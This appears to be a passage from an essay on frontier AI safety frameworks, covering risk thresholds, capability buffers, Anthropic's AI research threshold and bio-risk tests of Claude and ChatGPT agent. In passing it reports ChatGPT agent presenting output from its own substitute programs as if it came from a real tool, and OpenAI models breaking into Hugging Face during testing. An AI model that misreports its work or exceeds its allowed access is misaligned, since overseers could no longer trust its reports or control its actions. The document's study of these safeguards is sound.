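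At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate protection. They could base these thresholds on either capabilities or estimates of risk, and they have mostly chosen capabilities. When the Future of Life Institute compared developers' frameworks in late 2025, it found that almost all the thresholds were qualitative. Anthropic acknowledged in its framework at the time that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons.

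The exception was xAI, whose framework required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These numerical limits are not risk thresholds, because the company did not connect them to any threat scenario. If 1 in 20 attempts got past the safeguards in the invented example, the model would add about 0.5 per cent a year to the chance of an attack, 50 times the example's limit. The comparison is rough, because one answer to a restricted question may not help an attacker much.

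*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews criticism of these frameworks, including some researchers' calls for precise numerical risk thresholds so that outsiders can check whether a company has kept to them. Pistillo recommends safety cases and a standard list of simpler abilities that lead up to the dangerous ones. Developers could use such a list sooner than a numerical limit because they can already test for simple abilities, but they could not use it to work out how much risk they were accepting.

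### Attempts to calculate the risk

Researchers have started to build the models that a numerical limit would require. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers nine scenarios in which AI helps attackers. For each, the researchers estimate how much AI increases the expected harm and how much of the increase comes from each factor, such as the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage it does. They distinguish between AI making attacks succeed more often, making them more frequent, and shifting them to different targets.

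Each type of increase calls for a different response. If AI mainly makes existing criminals more productive, a company might limit how many requests each account can make. If it mainly lets them attack better-defended targets, the company might restrict the model's most advanced abilities to vetted users. A single figure for total risk would not help anyone choose between these measures.

The researchers used language models to supply some of the estimates, and they warn against basing decisions on the numbers without further validation. This warning is necessary because a language model can produce an estimate for every box in a diagram but may have no better evidence than the experts it replaces. If the same model fills in many boxes, its errors may all be in the same direction. For now, the method is more useful for identifying which assumptions matter most than for deciding whether a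 model meets a limit.

Raman and colleagues discuss another recent attempt, a workbook that adapts probabilistic risk assessment to AI. Engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries use this method to combine the likelihood and severity of many possible failures. Assessors work through a model's capabilities, areas of knowledge and effects on society, and receive a report card of risk levels. Raman and colleagues consider the workbook highly useful but warn that assessors who use nothing else may neglect dangers whose probability they cannot meaningfully estimate. They are not yet confident enough in any single method to recommend that regulators rely on it alone.

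Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because attacks are common and leave records. Researchers can compare a forecast of ransomware losses with the following year's actual losses. They can't check a forecast of AI-assisted pandemics in a similar way, and a model that predicts ransomware losses well may still be wrong about pandemics.

### Weaker standards or false precision

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, do not accept any of this as a reason to do without numerical limits. They argue that AI companies have replaced the standards of safety-critical industries with weaker ones and used a supposed arms race with China to justify it. A company may promise that its models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or stating an acceptable probability. Khlaaf and West also object to companies using the term "safety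 case", because a traditional safety case shows that a system meets an existing limit and, in their view, has nothing to prove if nobody has set one.

Their examples come mainly from military AI, but the argument applies to any model that could cause mass deaths. They point to safety integrity levels, which grade how reliably a protective system must work when needed. A system at the lowest level may fail between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times, and one at the highest between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 times. The safeguards in the invented example, which may let through 1 attempt in 1,000, fall on the boundary between the second and third of the four levels. A filter that fails 1 time in 20 belongs in the lowest. Engineers usually apply these levels to equipment that faces accidents, not attackers, so even this comparison makes the filter look better than it is.

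Khlaaf and West draw on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr recommended limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people, comparable to the risks people accept in daily life. He thought that technologists in a democracy should measure risks and let society decide which to accept. On this view, AI companies should not choose their own risk thresholds.

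The usual reply is that numerical limits for AI would give false precision. Starr could draw on records of accidents and disease, but there have been no AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks to count. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company could exploit the uncertainty to make the estimate it wants look plausible. The invented example supports this warning because its answer ranges from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000 when two estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, and a company could choose a figure near the lenient end without saying anything obviously false.

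This is a good argument against letting a single estimate decide whether a company may deploy a model, but a poor one against setting a limit. A limit expresses how much risk people are willing to accept, and they can decide that without knowing how risky a particular model is. Companies that use only capability thresholds also accept some probability of disaster without stating it. Khlaaf and West are right about the missing limits. They are less convincing when they dismiss dangerous capabilities as speculative, which was easier to do in April 2025, before Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity.

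Researchers agree more about who should set the limits. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice because most of the people at risk are not the company's customers. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51 to 78 per cent of experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds. Khlaaf and West want elected representatives and civil society to deliberate on them, and expect this to take years or even decades.

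Until then, developers can avoid false precision by reporting ranges. In the invented example, a developer whose safeguards let through 1 attempt in 5,000 would comfortably meet the limit on its best estimates. If both estimates were ten times too low, its risk would be 20 times the limit. The developer should give the regulator both results and its reasons for thinking the second unlikely.

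## Capability buffers and early-warning thresholds

Developers will often act too late if they wait to strengthen protections until a test shows that a model has reached a capability threshold. The model may have reached the threshold weeks before the test, or users may get better performance from it than the testers did, and new safeguards can take months to build. Developers therefore try to keep a capability buffer, a safety margin between a model's measured ability and the threshold, and to start strengthening protections when a model enters that margin.

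### Why test results come late

Developers test their models at intervals, but the models keep improving between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at least every three months. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. It lengthened the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. This was reasonable, since rushed tests miss abilities, but it doubled the time in which a model could pass a threshold unnoticed.

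The company also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and best-of-N, in which the model tries a task several times and the testers keep the best attempt. If a model solves a task one time in five and its attempts are independent, it has an 89 per cent chance of solving the task at least once in ten tries. A tester who allows one attempt will report a 20 per cent success rate, but an attacker who can make ten attempts and tell which one worked will have a success rate closer to 89 per cent.

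A model can also change after outsiders have tested it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reviewed an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and later found a substantial gap in abilities between that version and the final one.

Safeguards also take time to develop. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of becoming at least as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such discoveries. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The work still took seven and a half months, and a company that began only when a model crossed the threshold would have lacked this ability throughout that time.

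### Effective compute and the sixfold buffer

Anthropic measured its first buffer in effective compute, a quantity that combines the size of a training run with the efficiency of the developer's methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains it as a product:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

A model's effective compute is the amount of computation used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. The multiplier is how many times as much computation the methods of a reference year would need to produce an equally capable model. If a company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, and its methods are three times as efficient as those of the reference year, the model's effective compute is 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

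Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and to design the tests to trigger a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase away from the threshold. This buffer had to be larger than the increase between tests. A model just outside the sixfold buffer at one test would have four times the effective compute by the next, and could then grow by only another 6/4 = 1.5 times before reaching the threshold. If the buffer were only fourfold, the model would already be at the threshold by that second test.

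A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain were "not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". It could not confidently predict buffers with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It thought this posed minimal risk for the time being, because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions later.

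This was a serious gap, whatever the risk at the time. To know that a model is a factor of six short of a threshold, testers have to know what a model with six times the effective compute could do. A rope maker can establish a safety factor of six by loading a sample until it breaks, but Anthropic had adopted a similar factor without a way to find how much effective compute would bring a model to the threshold.

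### How long a buffer lasts

A buffer is useful for the time it gives a developer to prepare, and that depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a buffer of *B* lasts

months = 12 × ln *B* / ln *g*

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy gives an example of normal progress in which computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If the rate of progress doubled, two years of that growth would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). These figures are illustrative, but they show how quickly progress can use up a fixed buffer.

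| Pace of progress | Growth in effective compute per year | Sixfold buffer lasts | Time left if the next test comes after fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9 times | 9.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 1.5 times normal | 27 times | 6.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Twice normal | 81 times | 4.9 months | 1.1 months |
| Three times normal | 729 times | 3.3 months | 3 weeks |

The last column shows the worst case, in which a model was just outside the buffer at the previous test. Even at the normal pace, the developer would then have little more than two months to finish its safeguards.

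During the seven and a half months that Anthropic spent on its red-teaming goal, effective compute would have grown about fourfold at the normal pace, within a sixfold buffer. At twice the pace, it would have grown about sixteenfold and exceeded the buffer. Effective compute would also grow ninefold in six months at the doubled pace, so a company that tested only every six months could miss a model passing through the whole buffer.

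If the rate of progress doubles, a developer needs to square the buffer, from sixfold to 36-fold, to keep the same ten months of warning. Forecasters who could not confidently predict the effect of a sixfold increase would then have to predict the effect of a 36-fold one. Testing more often shortens the delay between tests but does not speed up the building of safeguards. A developer would do better to build the safeguards before it needs them, or to slow down.

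### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind defines its buffer by time. The company runs early-warning evaluations for its Critical Capability Levels and sets an alert threshold at the point where a model might reach a level before the next round of tests. In 2025, it found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for its first cybersecurity level, though not the level itself, so it planned to test more often and speed up work on protections.

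This arrangement is more practical than a fixed multiple of effective compute because it is based on whether the developer can safely wait until the next test. But the alert threshold still depends on a forecast of the rate of progress. If that rate doubles, the developer has to lower the threshold or test twice as often. An outsider who learns only that a model has set off an alert cannot tell how much time is left.

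Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added Tracked Capability Levels, a tier below the critical levels. An early-warning alert depends on a score in particular tests, which can become too easy. A lower capability level instead describes something a model can do, so a developer can attach lighter protections to it and keep the level even after replacing the tests.

### Whether scores are good enough to support a buffer

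Any capability buffer depends on testers knowing roughly how capable a model is now, and they can be badly wrong about this. GPT-4 Turbo became much better at buffer overflow tasks when it was given better supporting software, although its training had not changed. A developer that measured its buffer in effective compute, counting only training, would have missed most of the improvement.

A large gain from better elicitation on one kind of task suggests that developers need a separate allowance for elicitation, but it doesn't show that every test understates ability as badly. Nobody has a reliable rate for converting such gains into effective compute. Outside testers probably need the largest allowance. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had access to the model for ten business days and ran only a few tests. It relied mainly on earlier trends and on information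 from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

Computing power widens the gap between what outside testers and a company's own researchers see of a model. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times the computing power ordinary users have. This is a rough guess, but even a much smaller ratio would leave outside testers seeing less.

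Tests also run out of difficult questions. If a model gets nearly everything right, testers can't tell how far its abilities exceed what the test can measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that the model completes half the time. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite would take a person 16 hours or more, and that Mythos Preview was at the upper end of what the suite could measure. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement was becoming more difficult.

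The other assumption behind a buffer is that ability grows smoothly. Even if it does so at each step of a task, success at the whole task can rise abruptly. Take a task of 50 steps, all of which must go right:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |

A developer that tests only the whole task will see almost no progress until shortly before the model becomes good at it. Testing the individual steps gives much more warning, which is a reason to base buffers on simpler abilities. Real steps, like the stages of a biological attack, are not independent, so the true curve would be less neat.

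Overall measures of capability can also rise smoothly while a particular ability jumps. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described an internal model known only as Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's index of general capability, or about a month of progress. It scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 54.8 for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understated Model 2's capability because Anthropic had not trained it for a broad range of skills. Either way, a buffer of a month or two on the general index would have given little warning of a 12-point rise in research ability.

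Even a steady trend can change speed. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that time horizons have recently doubled about every 3.5 months, compared with every seven months in METR's original estimate. If a developer set a threshold at 16-hour tasks and its model could manage four-hour ones, the model would be two doublings away. The developer would have 14 months of warning at the original rate, but seven at the recent one.

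Capabilities seem to grow regularly enough, at least on broad measures, for a buffer to be worth having, but not regularly enough to trust its exact size. Anthropic now lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation in the part of its Risk Report that argues its models are unlikely to cause catastrophe through misalignment.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic set one of its capability thresholds for AI that automates research and development, partly because faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. Crossing this threshold would therefore shorten every other buffer.

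Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The second condition requires the company to "observe or expect" progress in overall capabilities at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, explains much of the doubling.

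The words "or expect" provide a kind of buffer because they let the company act on a forecast. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) points out that this is necessary because benchmark scores measure finished models, so by the time they show faster progress, the research behind it is already over. The published estimates of Anthropic's speed-up rose as new models arrived. According to Mowshowitz, one of the company's system cards put it at 1.5 times or more six weeks before METR's November report, another put it at about 1.7, and adding the newest internal models raised it to about 1.9.

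In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the version of the threshold then in force, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. As an extra precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It had already strengthened its protections in 2025 because of similar doubts about biological weapons.

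In its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the evidence inadequate to show it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automated research, and asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

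The August Risk Report included leading indicators. It rated the risk from automated research as "low" as of 15 July, though with less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), because the company's best task-based tests had saturated. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up progress "by less than a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

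METR, which had access to the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. "Less than a factor of 2" was accurate for that number but misleading about the danger, because with normal growth of nine times a year, a sixfold buffer would last only about two days longer at 1.97 times the normal pace than at exactly twice. A company that kept even a 10 per cent margin below this threshold would have treated it as reached.

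In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the company's "early warning threshold". Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The disagreement was narrow, and it became public almost four months after 15 July.

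METR published a broader study the same day. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

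When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration was an error in the starting point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

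Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company had warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing, as amended on 2 November, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

On 10 November, in a second amendment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The company reached this conclusion from its forecasts for later models and the general pace of its progress, not from anything it had seen current models do. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the announcement was about the company's overall progress, not that model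 alone.

### What crossing it changed

The policy does not require Anthropic to stop anything at this threshold. It lists measures that the company plans to take:

- ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- complete logs of important AI development work, which AI systems search for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or by models
- systematic tests of its models' alignment
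- internal attacks on its safeguards that outperform its bug bounty
- public reports on all of this, with outside review

Anthropic did some of this work before the threshold was reached. It had launched the security projects by April and met the red-teaming goal in October. A buffer is meant to allow this early preparation, which deserves credit, although the preparation also means that the announcement itself changed less. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, and Anthropic said in the prospectus only that it was "evaluating the implications".

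The policy's recommendations for the whole industry, which do not bind Anthropic, are much stricter. Under them, a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its models or stealing their weights. The argument should also cover the developer's own employees, including the chief executive. Anthropic paused general releases at the end of November, which its policy permits but does not require.

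Acting on a forecast was right, because proof of a doubling would have come only after the doubling had been under way for some time. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. If a company may use private expectations to decide whether it has met a threshold, nobody outside would be able to object when it decides that it has not. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good decisions about releases so far, but he expects companies to rewrite a threshold or find a way round it when crossing it looks harmless to them, and he would rather they honoured it even then.

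An earlier threshold that is easier to check would help, and Anthropic's policy says that adding some may be sensible. One candidate is a doubling of researchers' productivity. This is very different from Anthropic's existing threshold, which, as the company clarified in April 2026, is a doubling of progress in overall capabilities.

Cotra's simple model estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple every year, so together they grow 9 times in one year and 81 times in two. To fit that growth of 81 times into one year while computing power still only triples, efficiency has to improve 81/3 = 27 times, which is three normal years of improvement. Efficiency improves through researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these count equally, researchers have to work 3² = 9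 times as fast to make up for experiments that have not sped up. Cotra's own range is about 4 to 9 times, rising to perhaps 10 as the easier discoveries run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

In the other direction, if researchers worked twice as fast, efficiency would improve only about 1.4 (√2) times as fast, and overall progress would speed up by about 20 per cent. A sixfold buffer would then last eight months, compared with less than five at Anthropic's actual threshold. To detect this speedup, the company would have to measure productivity better than it did in its February survey, with the larger sample and finer answer choices that METR recommended.

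## Acting when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

Capability tests are often inconclusive. A model may beat experts on one biology test and do badly on another, leaving its testers unsure whether it could help a novice make a weapon. Its developer can keep the existing safeguards until tests show that the model is dangerous, or strengthen them unless tests rule the danger out. The choice depends on who should bear the burden of proof. Criminal courts acquit a defendant whose guilt is in doubt, whereas drug regulators keep a new medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe enough.

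### What each mistake costs

Suppose stronger safeguards cost $200 million a year in computing, staff and lost business. Without them, a dangerous model would cause $20 billion a year in expected harm, for instance through a 2 per cent annual chance of an attack that costs $1 trillion. For simplicity, assume the safeguards prevent all of it.

| | The model is dangerous | The model is not dangerous |
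|---|---|---|
| Developer acts on doubt | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Developer waits for proof | $20 billion | Nothing |

Acting on doubt is cheaper whenever

probability that the model is dangerous > cost of safeguards / harm they would prevent

which here is 0.2/20, or 1 per cent. If inconclusive tests leave a 10 per cent chance of danger, waiting costs $2 billion a year on average, ten times as much as the safeguards. A developer that acted on doubt with ten such models would probably be wrong about nine of them and would still come out well ahead.

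However, if false alarms also blocked so much legitimate biology work that delayed medicines cost $5 billion a year, the break-even probability would rise to 25 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of danger would no longer justify the safeguards. If the safeguards prevented only half the harm at the same cost, the break-even probability would double.

There is usually a gap between the highest test result that rules out a dangerous capability and the lowest one that proves it. A developer that strengthens its safeguards as soon as it can no longer rule the capability out, instead of waiting for proof, gains a safety margin as wide as this gap. The width depends on the quality of the tests, whereas Anthropic chose the size of its sixfold buffer. Poorer tests produce a wider margin, which is roughly as it should be. A developer can therefore reduce its false alarms by building better tests,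 but also by declaring weak tests conclusive.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its "ASL-3" protections, which were stricter than those on any of its earlier models, without having determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company's policy at the time required stronger protections if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. The threshold was an earlier version of the one for helping people with a basic technical background to make weapons, and it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

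In the model's system card, a report on its tests, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, which can show that it has crossed it. Most of its tests were rule-out tests, because ruling in usually requires difficult trials with people. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25 per cent, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63.

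| Test | Low enough to rule danger out | High enough to show danger | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to the internet group | 2.8 times or less | 5 times or more | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| First long virology task | Below 50% | Above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Below 50% | Above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |

Opus 4's result in the planning trial was only just inside the range that Anthropic considered acceptable. If the internet group had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, the same plans would have scored 2.9 times as high as that group's, which is outside the range. With such small groups, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance. The trial also had almost no power to show danger. Because the internet group averaged 25 per cent, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, short of the fivefold increase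 that Anthropic had set as its upper mark.

The other evidence was mixed. Outside experts who probed the model saw substantially more risk in some of the steps toward a weapon, but the model made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than an older Claude model and well below the 27 that would have caused concern. Anthropic did not know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with theory, or how much a better plan on paper would help someone carry out a real attack.

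Anthropic acted anyway partly for practical reasons. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after its previous model to strengthen protections on the next one whether or not tests showed a need, so that the protections would be ready in time and staff could start finding their faults. It also observed that as models approach a threshold, it takes longer to determine whether they have crossed it. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the worry was that a novice terrorist could make a far more destructive weapon than he otherwise could. The new measures included filters that block help with biological weapons, a bug bounty, exemptions for vetted users, and more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the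 model's weights.

This was a sensible decision, but Anthropic did not apply the same burden of proof to Sonnet 4. It released Sonnet 4 at the same time under the older protections, although both of the model's virology scores were too high to rule out danger. Anthropic pointed out that Sonnet 4 scored below the threshold that would show danger on this test, which is what a developer that waits for proof of danger would argue. It had other grounds for treating the models differently, since Deloitte's experts found Sonnet 4 about as capable as its predecessor and clearly less capable than Opus 4. Still, someone who knew only the published thresholds could not have predicted both decisions.

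### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI faced a similar choice two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for the user. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treats the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, which means it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company acknowledges that it has no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

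The tests did not show a dramatic advance. The agent scored higher than earlier models on questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, but below the 42 per cent median for scientists with doctorates. It did no better than its predecessors at troubleshooting virology experiments, though even the much older GPT-4o had beaten the average human there. Its main strength was finding and combining obscure information. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. When it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's.

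Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that had no safeguards. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. A less experienced user would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model's errors could set a semi-experienced person back by months. The experts worried most about a persistent, resourceful novice.

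OpenAI's stated reason was that its earlier models were already on the cusp of High, and several small improvements together could take a model past that threshold. Suppose a test cannot reliably detect a difference of less than 10 points, and each new model scores 3 points higher than the last. Comparing each model with the one before it will not reliably reveal a change, but after five upgrades the score will have risen by 15 points. A company that checks only whether each new model is noticeably more dangerous than the last could cross any threshold this way.

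*GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes OpenAI's list of the new safeguards, which included training the model to refuse risky biology requests, always-on filters, monitors that read the model's reasoning, and a process for acting against offenders. The decision also changed what OpenAI had to prove because, as *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* notes, the company was for the first time relying on its safeguards to make a system safe, and no longer just on the system's lack of dangerous abilities. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praised the classification as a model for other developers. A few weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card repeated the decision for the company's next major model in nearly the same words.

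OpenAI did not extend this caution to cybersecurity. It found the agent comparable to o3 and below the High threshold, although it warned that such results are a lower limit on what a model can do. There was less reason for doubt here, because no model completed the company's simulated attack on an online shop's network without being given part of the solution.

### What a laboratory trial found afterwards

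Both companies had relied mainly on written tests. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg asked whether one can learn much from such tests about an amateur's chances of developing a weapon. The best evidence so far comes from the laboratory trial with 153 novices that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

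The participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, with the safety filters off. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from.

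Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help more with growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with it and 55 per cent without, and those who succeeded with AI did so about six days sooner. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

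This is some evidence that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed Anthropic's threshold, and weaker evidence about ChatGPT agent, which is not among the models listed. But so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Someone who thought beforehand that there was a 30 per cent chance of such a doubling, and otherwise no effect, should lower that to about 15 per cent after seeing how many people finished. In the earlier example, a 15 per cent chance still easily justifies safeguards that cost $200 million a year, but not those that cost $5 billion.

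Neither company could have waited for this result, so it does not make either decision a mistake. It appeared nine months after Opus 4's release, when Anthropic had already moved on to Opus 4.6. A trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling would need roughly 900 people, each attending up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. Good evidence about this kind of danger takes longer to collect than a model stays current, so a developer that waits for proof will usually have replaced the model before the proof arrives.

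The trial should still make developers less confident in written tests and expert opinion. Before it began, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the people with AI would finish, about five times the actual figure.

Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and those steps would make a real attempt harder. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with access never showed a model a photograph of their work. Later models make fewer mistakes, and software that guides the user or automates laboratory work could remove some of the difficulties that stopped these novices. The trial also provides no evidence about trained teams, who matter most for the higher biological threshold that Anthropic has been trying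 to rule out in 2026.

### Ruling danger out in 2026

Anthropic found the AI research threshold harder to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6. A model over that threshold would have needed a written case that the company had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic had already promised, when it launched Opus 4.5, to publish a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, even one it judged to be below the threshold. When a threshold is hard to rule out, publishing a report is far less burdensome than restricting the model, and the report may be useful even if the model turns out to be below the threshold.

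The higher biological threshold, which concerns the rare expertise needed for novel weapons, has also become harder to rule out. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached it, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed, but objected that the conclusion depended heavily on a few experts whose work no third party had checked.

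In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. The system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes tests in which expert teams used the model on two demanding research problems, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overstated how new an idea was or cited barely relevant research.

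Mowshowitz agreed with the decision because one modest improvement was unlikely to have carried the model across the threshold. But he wanted to know what number would have crossed it, and he doubted that this method would detect a sudden jump in capability before it happened. His doubt seems justified, because the model already saves experts a great deal of time and its feasibility scores appear to be low because of its poor judgement. If someone corrected that weakness, perhaps by having a second model criticise the first one's work, feasibility could rise abruptly even though the model's knowledge stayed the same. Anthropic could test for this by giving a team an experienced adviser to supply the missing judgement and measuring how much the score improves.

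Anthropic has restricted access without waiting for the threshold. Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because skilled attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Organisations that do biomedical research can apply for Mythos instead (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Vetting of this kind makes precautionary restrictions much less harmful, because the people who lose most from a false alarm have another route to access.

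OpenAI has had firmer evidence in cybersecurity than in biology, and further tests settled its early doubts about whether Astra had reached Critical. Testers can let a model attack a copy of a real network and see whether it gets in, but nobody can ethically carry out a complete biological attack as a test. Waiting for proof is therefore less reckless in cybersecurity, though still risky, as OpenAI learned when its models broke into Hugging Face during testing.

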